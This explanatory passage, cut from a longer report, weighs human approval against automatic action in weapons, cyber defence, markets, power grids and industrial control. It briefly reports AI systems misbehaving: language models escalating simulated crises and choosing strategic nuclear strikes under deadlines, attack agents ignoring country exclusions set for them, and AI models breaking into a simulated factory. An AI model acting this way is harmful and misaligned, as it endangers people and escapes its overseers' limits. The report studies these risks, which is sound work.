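| Stopping a rocket fired at a vehicle | Under half a second | Whether the system is on, and what it may fire at |
| Stopping a missile first seen 25 km from a ship | About 28 to 83 seconds | The same, and sometimes a veto |
| Stopping an intruder from spreading through a network | Seconds to hours | Which automatic responses to allow, and what to do next |
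| Patching a flaw | Days to months, sometimes none | Nearly everything |

### Limits set in advance

When nobody has time to approve a shot, people have to decide beforehand when the system may fire, where, and at what. A vehicle's crew might switch on its protection system only after leaving the base. They might stop it from firing toward the side where their own infantry are walking, because an interceptor can injure people nearby, and allow fire only at objects approaching faster than 100 metres a second. With these limits, the system would not fire at a small drone carrying a bomb at 20 metres a second, or at a rocket coming from the blocked side.

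Limits work best when they are based on something the sensors measure reliably. A ship's crew may want automatic fire against missiles but never against airliners. Height would help separate the two, since many anti-ship missiles skim the waves. Some anti-ship missiles fly no faster than an airliner, which cruises at about 250 metres a second, so speed won't separate them.

A "missiles only" rule is much weaker if the software decides what counts as a missile. It would have allowed the Patriot battery to fire at the British Tornado, which the software had classified as a missile. A no-fire corridor for returning aircraft would have depended on the jet's position rather than on that classification.

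An analysis from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, classes both vehicle protection and the Aegis ship defence system as physical systems that decide at machine speed. It rates their risk of escalation as fairly low when they only defend and a person can step in, though they could still shoot down a civilian aircraft. It predicts that cyber defence will leave people out of the decision altogether. Some cyber defence does, but much of it is slow enough for a person to check.

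### How quickly attackers use a new flaw

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues for removing human approval from some cyber responses. In its example, defensive AI finds a flaw and writes a patch, then waits for a person to review it, while an attacker's AI writes an exploit for the same flaw within minutes. The article supports keeping human review wherever it catches real errors, and treats lethal force as a harder case.

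Its main evidence comes from the Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first known attack that uses it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The article also repeats a projection of one minute by 2028. StackHawk, a security company, has since reported that the first known attack in 2026 came an average of 23 hours before disclosure, even with the extremes excluded. That average is already lower than the projection, and it means attackers were typically using these flaws before the public knew about them.

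But such averages include only flaws that somebody exploited. Google researchers saw attackers use 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

Other data show much longer delays. *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) examined 1,732 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 242 days. About 13% were confirmed as exploited on or before the day of publication, and 45% more than a year after it.

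Dates explain part of the disagreement. The government catalogue began only in 2021, so older flaws entered it late, and according to the Zero Day Clock's own site, a listing date is not when exploitation began. The clock's average could be too short if it groups flaws by year of publication. A flaw published in August 2026 cannot yet have a delay of a year, so the latest average would rise as slower attacks are recorded.

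Some cyberattacks happen very fast. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) studied attacks on flaws for which someone had published demonstration code, and found that 88% of those it observed in the first half of the year came within 48 hours of the code's release. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that a freely downloadable AI model turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google reported in November the first AI system it had seen find flaws and break in through them without a human in the loop.

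Defenders are far slower, with organisations taking a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). This weakens The Cipher Brief's example, because a full day of human review would be about 1% of that time, and removing the reviewer would barely help. Organisations also have to test the patch, find the affected machines and wait for a time when they can be restarted. When attackers strike before a patch exists, the reviewer has nothing to approve and so causes no delay.

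Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* recommends restrictions that managers approve in advance, for use while repairs are pending. For example, a company could agree that staff will immediately disconnect its print server from the internet if anyone reports a serious flaw in it. People would still make the decision, but they would make it before any attack.

### How quickly intruders spread

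GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, recorded how quickly one attacker worked. On 27 August 2026, the makers of the office printing program PaperCut published a security warning. On 31 August, an attacker with a team of AI agents started from an empty workspace and broke into a real victim in just under four hours. The next morning, the agents entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 within an hour. They eventually reached at least 395.

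Anyone who had installed the fix within four days would have escaped the attack, and four days is enough for a person to review a patch. Organisations without the fix had much less time to respond. The attacker took full control of a US high school's network seven minutes after getting in. But GreyNoise saw full control at only 12 organisations, and at least one firewall stopped an attack automatically.

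"Breakout time" is how long an intruder takes to move from the first computer to others. CrowdStrike's Global Threat Report (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 and a fastest time of 27 seconds. A five-minute approval would have come too late in the fastest case but would have left time to act in an intrusion of average speed.

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports data from the security firm Mandiant showing that the median delay between one criminal group breaking in and handing access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of investigations, so the 22-second figure does not describe how fast most intruders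 spread.

Mandiant also found that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. An automatic response cannot start until something detects the intruder, so better detection may save far more time than removing a five-minute approval.

### 300,000 actions during a five-minute review

Suppose defensive software takes 1,000 actions a second, such as blocking connections or locking accounts. A supervisor notices something odd and spends five minutes looking into it:

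1,000 actions × 300 seconds = 300,000 actions

If the software takes 300,000 actions during the review and one in 10,000 is wrong, it makes 30 mistakes. Approving each action first would avoid those mistakes, but even at the five seconds proposed for lethal decisions, the approvals would take one person about 417 hours.

The alternative is to limit how much the software can do before a person looks. If it takes *r* actions a second, a review takes *t* seconds, and the software must stop after *N* actions until someone renews its permission, then

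actions before a person can step in = the smaller of *r* × *t* and *N*

A cap of 200 limits the software to 200 actions, no matter how fast it runs or how slow the reviewer is. An attacker could exploit the cap by setting off 200 false alarms and then starting the real attack. A separate cap for each type of action would make this harder.

Which actions should need approval depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose one alarm in five is real. If breakout times are exponentially distributed with an average of 29 minutes, about 16% of intruders will spread to other machines during a five-minute review. If each spread takes 1,000 hours of staff time to fix, the review adds an average of 0.2 × 0.16 × 1,000, or about 32 hours of work per alarm.

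Cutting off an innocent employee's laptop might waste an hour. If four in five intrusion alarms are false, acting immediately wastes less than an hour per alarm on average, so the software should act first and let a person reverse it later. Cutting off a hospital's records server by mistake might waste 500 hours, or an average of 400 hours per alarm. A person should make that decision, even though some intruders will spread before the person decides.

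The Cipher Brief's argument is strongest where software acts too fast for a human check, but even there it supports automatic action only when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo.

The attacker in the PaperCut case also set limits, giving the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid. But according to GreyNoise, about 20 of the 440 compromised systems were in those countries, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise does not know why. A military that wants its software to stay out of certain networks should therefore block their addresses with a separate filter that the AI cannot change.

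### When two automatic systems react to each other

A cap controls one side's software. A different danger appears when two systems treat each other's responses as new attacks. Imagine that country A's cyber defences answer every probe of its network by probing the source a little harder, and country B's do the same. If each response is *g* times as large as the one before, then after *n* responses

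size of response = size of first probe × gⁿ

When each response is 10% larger than the last, the hundredth is nearly 14,000 times as large as the first probe. At one response a second, reaching that size takes less than two minutes, which leaves people no chance to notice the escalation. At one a day, it takes more than three months, and somebody would probably question it. If each response is 10% smaller, the exchange dies out at any speed, so the rules for responding determine whether it escalates.

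RAND, a US research organisation, explored this danger in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players acted out a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had large numbers of autonomous systems. China left many decisions to AI but had crews on many of its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan left more decisions to people and sent more uncrewed craft.

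In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. During a joint exercise, the United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the Americans could not see why. When the blockade failed, China stopped civilian ships from leaving port and sank an uncrewed cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, and the Americans were considering an attack on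 Chinese aircraft carriers when the game ended.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame, but the sequence of moves suggests that other factors also mattered. The Americans misunderstood a slow blockade by one ship, and China may have thought it safe to destroy machines with nobody on board. More time would not necessarily have revealed the AI's purpose. RAND found that escalation was less likely when people made the decisions and most of the forces in the field were machines, but in the game this arrangement also let China take the initiative.

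This was one exploratory game, and different players might have made different choices. The players were also people who had to imagine how autonomous systems would behave. Later experiments replaced the players with AI models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which eight AI "nation agents" chose among 27 actions over a simulated 14-day crisis. Every model tested escalated at first, and none reduced tensions over the course of the crisis.

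In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play national leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Both sides moved at the same time, and each could announce one intention and do something else. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, as if a unit had misunderstood its orders, and showed the change only to the side that had made the move. No model backed down completely, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

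Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, partly because it was passive, but won 75% of the games with one and became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. The games had winners and losers, which may have encouraged aggression, and developers have since replaced all three models. Still, tests without time pressure could misrepresent how a model would act in a crisis.

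### What pauses did in financial markets

Stock exchanges have more experience than armies with machines that react to one another, and some exchanges automatically stop trading when prices move too fast. On 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, a trader used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

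That rule created a feedback loop. High-speed trading programs passed contracts among themselves, which raised the volume without adding buyers who would keep the contracts. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the selling program would raise its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., longer-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts on balance, while others bought about 50,000. The price fell 5% in four and a half minutes.

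At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, selling eased, more buyers appeared and the price recovered. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to place new orders.

CME Group was judging its own safeguard, and the recovery may already have been starting when the halt came at the day's lowest price. But such a short pause could plausibly work without anyone reaching a considered judgement in those five seconds. Buyers existed, and the halt gave their orders time to arrive while the selling program could not trade.

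Even then, the pause covered only one market, and some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices, as low as a penny. A regulators' advisory committee thought five seconds might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The exchange now pauses trading in S&P 500 futures for two minutes if they move 3.5% within an hour outside US trading hours, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

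The US trading firm Knight Capital needed a limit on its own software. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and an old program on that server sent millions of unwanted orders. Before the market opened, the firm's computers had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error, but nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff made the losses worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

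Knight's staff had 45 minutes, far longer than any missile crew gets, but did not understand the fault. The firm lost about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, an automatic stop at $20 million in losses would have ended the trading after about two minutes, without anyone having to find the cause.

In China, pausing trading may have made selling worse. From January 2016, a rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main share index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The rule closed the market on 4 January, the first trading day it applied. On 7 January the index fell 5% in under 15 minutes, and was down 7% within a couple of minutes of trading resuming. Regulators withdrew the rule that evening.

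Investors who feared being unable to sell later probably rushed to sell before the rule closed the market. Economists call this the magnet effect. The pause and the full closure were only two percentage points apart, while Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes steps at 7%, 13% and 20% for US index futures. Chinese investors also had reasons to sell that a 15-minute wait could not remove, including a weakening currency. Chinese shares kept falling that month without the rule, so it cannot have caused the whole decline.

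A military pause could also have a magnet effect. If two navies knew that their weapons would freeze after the first 50 shots, each would have a reason to fire as many of those shots as it could.

### Nobody can halt both sides

The five-second halt applied to every trader at once because all orders for the contract went through one exchange, which could refuse to complete them. Traders did not have to trust each other to stop. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, points out that a battlefield has no such central control.

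The paper suggests creating something similar by treaty. States would agree on a measure of escalation, based on things like the number of fighters, fronts and types of weapon. If this measure rose too quickly, every side's autonomous weapons and decision-support systems would pause or scale back attacks, while sensors kept running so that commanders could see what was happening. The paper acknowledges that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the pause, and that defenders might lose ground during it.

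Verification is harder because each side would need to know that the other's software had stopped, and neither would trust the other at that point. If only one side stopped, it could lose ships or soldiers within minutes.

The flash crash suggests, though only weakly, that a one-sided pause can do harm. During the crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. An early hypothesis from regulators, reported in Euromoney's *FX comment*, was that this mismatch made the disruption worse.

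A country can still limit its own part in a spiral. It could allow its automatic cyber defences to block traffic, lock accounts and disconnect machines on its own network, but not to act on anyone else's. The other side's software would then have no automatic counter-attack to respond to. The attacker's computers would keep running, and commanders might want to disable them. A person could make that decision, and would have more time to do so once the software had cut the intruder off.

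## What can power grids and industrial plants teach about steps and delays?

Power companies have long let machines respond to faults before people get involved. When a tree falls on a power line, a protective relay detects the surge in current and opens a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second. A person couldn't approve that in time, and doesn't need to, because a line with no current is safe. Some breakers then automatically reconnect the line once or twice, since many faults clear by themselves. If the fault remains, people find the tree, repair the line and decide when to switch it back on.

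Factories use independent safety systems in much the same way. Suppose a control system keeps a chemical tank at 80°C, and a separate safety system with its own thermometer cuts the heat at 100°C. If the controls fail once in ten years and the safety system misses one failure in 100, the tank overheats about once in 1,000 years. That figure holds only if the thermometers are separate, because a shared one could give both systems the same wrong reading, just as the shared image could mislead all three officers.

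Relays and safety systems shut equipment down quickly and leave restarting to people. With an autonomous weapon, the fast automatic action is often the attack, which may be the harm. A breaker that opens by mistake leaves a street dark for an hour, but nobody can undo a mistaken missile strike. An army could still copy the relay by automating only the decision to stop. For example, an attack drone could abort its dive if it left its assigned area, while only a person could start an attack. This would not help a ship under missile attack, because the ship is not safe if it holds fire.

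### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear engineers design plants to stay safe for a set time after a fault, called the grace period, even if nobody in the control room does anything. Designers commonly allow 30 minutes for actions in the control room and an hour for jobs elsewhere in the plant. Typical grace periods range from about 20 minutes to 12 hours, but some newer designs have much longer ones. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to keep its core cool for 72 hours without operators or outside power.

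Operators may act sooner, but the designers cannot count on it. *SSG-2 (Rev. 1) Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), covers the calculations that designers use to show that a plant's barriers will prevent an uncontrolled release of radioactive material. To check a 30-minute grace period, an analyst can simulate an accident in which the crew does nothing for half an hour. If the fuel overheats after 20 minutes, the designers have to change the plant.

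One way to lengthen the grace period is to add water. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and in a simplified case

grace period = heat the water can absorb ÷ rate of heating

Suppose 100 tonnes of water can warm by 50°C before it boils, and the reactor heats it at 10 megawatts. The water can absorb about 21,000 megajoules, which takes 35 minutes. With 200 tonnes, the crew would have 70 minutes. The control-room estimates described earlier suggest that this much extra time makes a missed diagnosis much less likely.

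Armed forces can sometimes create a decision window in the same way. In the earlier example, a ship that detected the slower missile 25 kilometres away had 83 seconds to stop it. If an aircraft's radar detects the missile at 75 kilometres, the ship has 250 seconds. The aircraft costs far more than instructing the crew to act faster, but it gives the crew time to call another ship.

A grace period helps only if people can do something useful before it ends. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators that powered the cooling systems. Workers could not restore cooling in time, and three cores melted. The IAEA later revised its plant design standard to take account of the accident (IAEA, 2016).

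### A blackout in 90 seconds

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost electricity in a cascade that left operators almost no time to act. Grid voltage has to stay within limits. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. When a generator disconnects, the grid loses its output and may also lose some of that absorption.

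The times and losses below come from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid twice; operators calm it, but their measures raise the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
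| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts start to disconnect across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

An operator who noticed the Granada failure had 22 seconds before the two countries' grids began to lose synchronism. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when voltage was low, and a person had to decide to reconnect them and then switch them on by hand.

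Some of the machines acted too quickly. Many generators have protection that disconnects them if the voltage gets too high. Investigators found that some generators disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and that some did so instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and set off more disconnections.

The panel therefore recommended removing a human step by automating the control of shunt reactors. It also recommended adding a machine delay, with grid operators checking that generators both tolerate the required voltages and wait a minimum time before disconnecting. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes both recommendations. Requiring approval for every action would have made the shunt reactors even slower, and removing every delay would have made the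 generators disconnect even sooner.

A wider safety margin would also have helped. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, so the margin was 5 kilovolts at most. Under the 420-kilovolt limit used elsewhere in Europe, it would have been 15 or 20. If voltage rose by half a kilovolt a second, a 5-kilovolt margin would last 10 seconds and a 20-kilovolt margin 40 seconds. Forty seconds still gives a person very little time to act but could be plenty for an automatic switch.

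Automatic defences in Spain and Portugal activated as designed, but engineers had built them mainly for a shortage of generation. They cut off customers, which could not stop the voltage from rising. Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, told Enlit that it did not fail and that it had already adopted, or was adopting, many of the recommendations.

The blackout shows that a state that is safe for one machine can be dangerous when many machines enter it at once. Disconnecting can protect a single generator, but if hundreds disconnect together, the whole grid can collapse. Similarly, if air-defence batteries all shut down on the same false signal, they would avoid shooting down a friendly aircraft but leave a city undefended.

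AI data centres could cause a related problem if many disconnect at once during a disturbance, suddenly leaving the grid with too much power. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) issued its highest level of alert about large computing loads. NERC found that models could not predict how 77% of the data-centre load it studied would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

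### An update that reached everyone at once

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world, then withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, including machines at hospitals and airlines, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

The update required CrowdStrike's software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one.

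CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch got past several checks. In the stress test, testers used a "wildcard", which accepts any value, for the 21st item, so the software never tried to read it. Four earlier updates had worked for the same reason. The automatic checker that approved the faulty update was designed on the assumption that the software would supply all 21 items. Neither these checks nor months of successful use had made the software read the 21st item, which would have exposed the fault.

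CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) treats the July update as configuration data rather than code, and such updates skipped those stages. Even customers who had chosen to delay new versions could receive it. An army could make the same mistake if it tested every change to a drone's program but sent out new lists of target shapes overnight.

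If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those computers first and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company might have taken longer than 78 minutes to notice fewer crashes, but 85,000 computers going offline would be hard to miss if somebody was watching. If it had waited another two hours after reaching 10%, the last computers would have received the update four hours late.

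A four-hour delay is a serious drawback for security software, since some intruders spread within minutes, but recovering from the crash took far longer. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows software was back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but technicians had to repair many of the others by hand. CrowdStrike now releases these updates in stages, with a waiting period at each stage, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

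Staged release works best when a fault appears quickly. The CrowdStrike fault crashed computers almost immediately, but faults in recognition software may appear much less often. If a drone's new software makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 flying hours, and 100 drones each fly for two hours, there is about a 2% chance that testers will see it. They would need a longer trial, or scenes chosen to trigger the mistake.

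The first group must also be unable to harm the rest. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off nationwide after its communications network became unstable. The contractor L3Harris had installed 400 new routers, but only 69 were operating, so the new equipment was still a small part of the network. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, a technician forced through the installation of one router in Arkansas without realising that its fibre-optic line was faulty. This set off a flood of messages across the network. L3Harris said the cause was an incompatibility between two types of router.

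The network became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres. Aircraft that had not taken off could safely stay on the ground, but about 3,500 were already in the air. Controllers and pilots landed them using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. There was early speculation that a new AI tool for managing air traffic had caused the failure, but its maker said the tool was not involved, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026).

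### Official advice on AI in operational technology

The most detailed official advice on AI in industrial control is the voluntary guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with other US agencies and partners from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

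The guidance advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. If AI changes the instructions that control a machine, the company should add points where a person has to step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

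To keep AI separate from the control network, the guidance recommends systems that push data out of that network rather than ones that give the AI a permanent way in. In CISA's example, an AI system predicts when a generator will need maintenance. It could receive a copy of the generator's readings through a one-way link and recommend a repair, and an engineer would decide whether to schedule it. A wrong prediction might waste a spare part, but the AI could not shut down the generator by itself.

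Under the guidance, companies should also be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation. They should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance has to get before they stop using it, and include ways to bypass it in their emergency plans. They should also train staff to check its output against other sensors or their own senses, since an engineer can hear a pump grinding without relying on the software.

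The call for human approval is compatible with the Iberian panel's call for automatic shunt reactors, because a shunt reactor can switch on without AI when voltage crosses a fixed limit. Engineers can test such a rule across the whole range of voltages, but they cannot test a language model on everything it might read. A utility could therefore use simple automation for jobs that take seconds and let AI advise on jobs that take hours.

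Separating networks can slow attackers, but it may not delay them for long. In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published laboratory tests in which AI models attacked a simulated factory with real industrial equipment. The models achieved their goals in all eight scenarios, although people had to approve risky actions. In one, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. Firewalls and separate networks delayed or blocked some actions, and in one test a setting that required local control prevented a remote motor start, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026).

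The models also found that the factory's supervisory system already had trusted connections to 14 industrial devices. Anyone who controlled that system could send commands to equipment and change what operators saw on their screens. A person approving each action would then be relying on information the attacker controlled.

A real attack was less successful. Between 2025 and 2026, an intruder using commercial AI models got into the office systems of a water utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico but failed to reach the equipment that controls the water. The security company Dragos recommended better separation and monitoring inside control networks, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

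More specific advice for electricity companies may come from a project that the research institute EPRI launched in August 2026 to help utilities assess AI before they use it to run the grid. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that the project has more than 25 founding members and plans a framework covering levels of autonomy, guardrails and different kinds of use. A utility could use such levels to require more proof before AI opens a breaker than before it drafts a maintenance schedule.

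### When nobody can run the plant by hand

A manual fallback needs equipment that works without the software. In 2026, an intruder at an Israeli food producer switched refrigeration valves to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors. The intruder also locked the operators out by changing the controller's credentials. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The "manual" setting was part of the software the intruder controlled, so it gave the operators no independent way to close the valves. Valves that operators could turn by hand would have been a better fallback.

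Simple plants can be easier to run without computers. When hackers took over a controller at a water station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand. Hammer also points out in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that US rules require gas pipeline operators to rehearse manual operation.

Even then, the company needs enough people. Hammer writes that remote connections let two people run a plant that used to need six. Suppose the plant has 60 valves, and each needs a minute of attention every ten minutes. Six people can look after all of them by hand, but two can manage only 20, so even a highly skilled pair may be unable to keep the whole plant running.

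Automation also gives operators less practice. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. If an operator used to handle 200 unusual events a year and software now handles 99% of them, the operator gets only two chances a year to practise. Those two are likely to be harder than average because the software could not handle them.

Spain's recovery from the blackout showed how difficult rarely used procedures can be. Operators tried to restart parts of the grid without outside power, a procedure called a black start. Several attempts failed, including in Galicia and Andalucía, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Voice communications also failed at some local grid companies and power stations. Portugal restored its grid after about 12 hours and Spain after about 16.

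The Iberian panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup communications that do not depend on public networks. Three years may be too long for the staff, even if it is suitable for the equipment. If 15% of a control room's staff leave and are replaced each year, about 39% of the staff after three years will have missed the last test.

Some systems may become too complicated for people to take over. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that in thousands of simulations of a power grid, performance began to slip as more operators used AI. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to the unexpected moves. If a real grid behaved like this, switching off the AI in an emergency could leave people in charge of a situation they did not understand. Operators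 would first need to bring the grid to a simpler state, perhaps by reducing power flows, while the AI still worked.

An army that relies on targeting software faces the same problems of staffing and practice. Suppose a headquarters handles 1,000 proposed targets a day with the software, but its staff can properly assess only 50 without it. A workable fallback would cut strikes to 50 a day when the software fails, and staff would have to rehearse working at that pace. If commanders still expected 1,000, staff would be under pressure to keep using software they knew was faulty.

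## When does delay cost more than it saves, and would rivals accept it?

A headquarters that cuts its strikes from 1,000 a day to 50 when its software fails may avoid some terrible mistakes, but it may also lose to an enemy whose software still works. The harm from waiting can rise suddenly. Suppose two warships 25 kilometres apart detect each other at the same moment, and both carry missiles that fly at 300 metres a second. One fires at once, and its missile will arrive in 83 seconds. The other crew can spend 60 seconds checking what it has seen and still fire back, but if it takes 90 seconds, the missile will hit before it fires.

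### The case for speed

A force that requires human approval can lose the use of most of its weapons to jamming. If a unit launches 20 drones and jamming cuts off 15 of them, only five can attack.

Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, argue that people will become a bottleneck in any system that links large numbers of uncrewed sensors and weapons. The machines have to act together while the battle keeps changing, so one late decision leaves the next one more out of date.

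A simple queue shows how quickly delays can grow. Suppose a group of drones sends 20 requests a minute to an operator who takes five seconds on each. The operator can answer 12 a minute, so the backlog grows by eight a minute. After ten minutes, 80 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait almost seven minutes. In that time, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel more than four kilometres.

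Hill and Gerras worry even more about how operators will cope. They compare operators to Lucy in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up and hides the ones she misses. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster. Military operators might approve recommendations in bundles, accept whatever the AI proposes, or change its settings without permission so that it refers fewer decisions to them. A commander who saw no backlog might then send them more work. The AI would be making most of the decisions, even though the force would still claim to have a human in the loop.

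This is a good argument against approvals that nobody has time to carry out, but a weaker one for removing people altogether. In the queue above, a second operator would raise capacity to 24 requests a minute, and no lasting backlog would form. Hill and Gerras reply that in the worst conditions everyone will be overloaded, so nobody will be free to help. They also assume that operators cannot slow the pace, which is true under missile attack but often false when their own commanders choose how many targets to strike. Their evidence from real operations is mainly two quotations from Israeli officers who used Lavender.

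Hill and Gerras also suggest that an AI built to weigh risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person using an AI built only to advise. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people judged job applicants to be less capable of complex thoughts and emotions when told that an algorithm had selected them. If operators saw targets selected by a machine in the same way, they could become less careful about human life. But the study was about hiring, and Hill and Gerras cite no test in which an autonomous weapon made the more compassionate choice.

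### The case for delay

A crew that waits can usually still fire later, but it cannot take back a missile it has fired. This matters most when the loss from waiting is recoverable, such as losing track of a truck that another drone can find tomorrow, and less when waiting could get the crew's ship sunk, which is also irreversible.

Speed also gives an advantage only while the other side is slower. If one navy cuts its review from 60 seconds to 10, it can fire 50 seconds sooner than its rival. Once the rival does the same, neither has an advantage and both have 50 fewer seconds to discover a mistake. But a short war might end before the rival catches up, so a government could still find the temporary advantage worth having.

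Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how such competition could make war more likely. Their main concern is a race to build AI far more capable than people, but they argue that the race would also speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire. Because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, rivals may also disagree about who is stronger and could go to war each expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI could also help, for example by monitoring arms-control agreements or reducing human misjudgement.

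### When waiting pays

The two cases can be compared with a simple rule. Waiting pays when

f × r × H > (1 − f) × C

Here *f* is the share of alarms that are false, and *r* is the share of false alarms that the extra time exposes. *H* is the harm from acting on a false alarm, and *C* is the added loss from answering a real attack late. The left side is the harm that waiting prevents, averaged over all alarms, and the right side is the loss that waiting adds.

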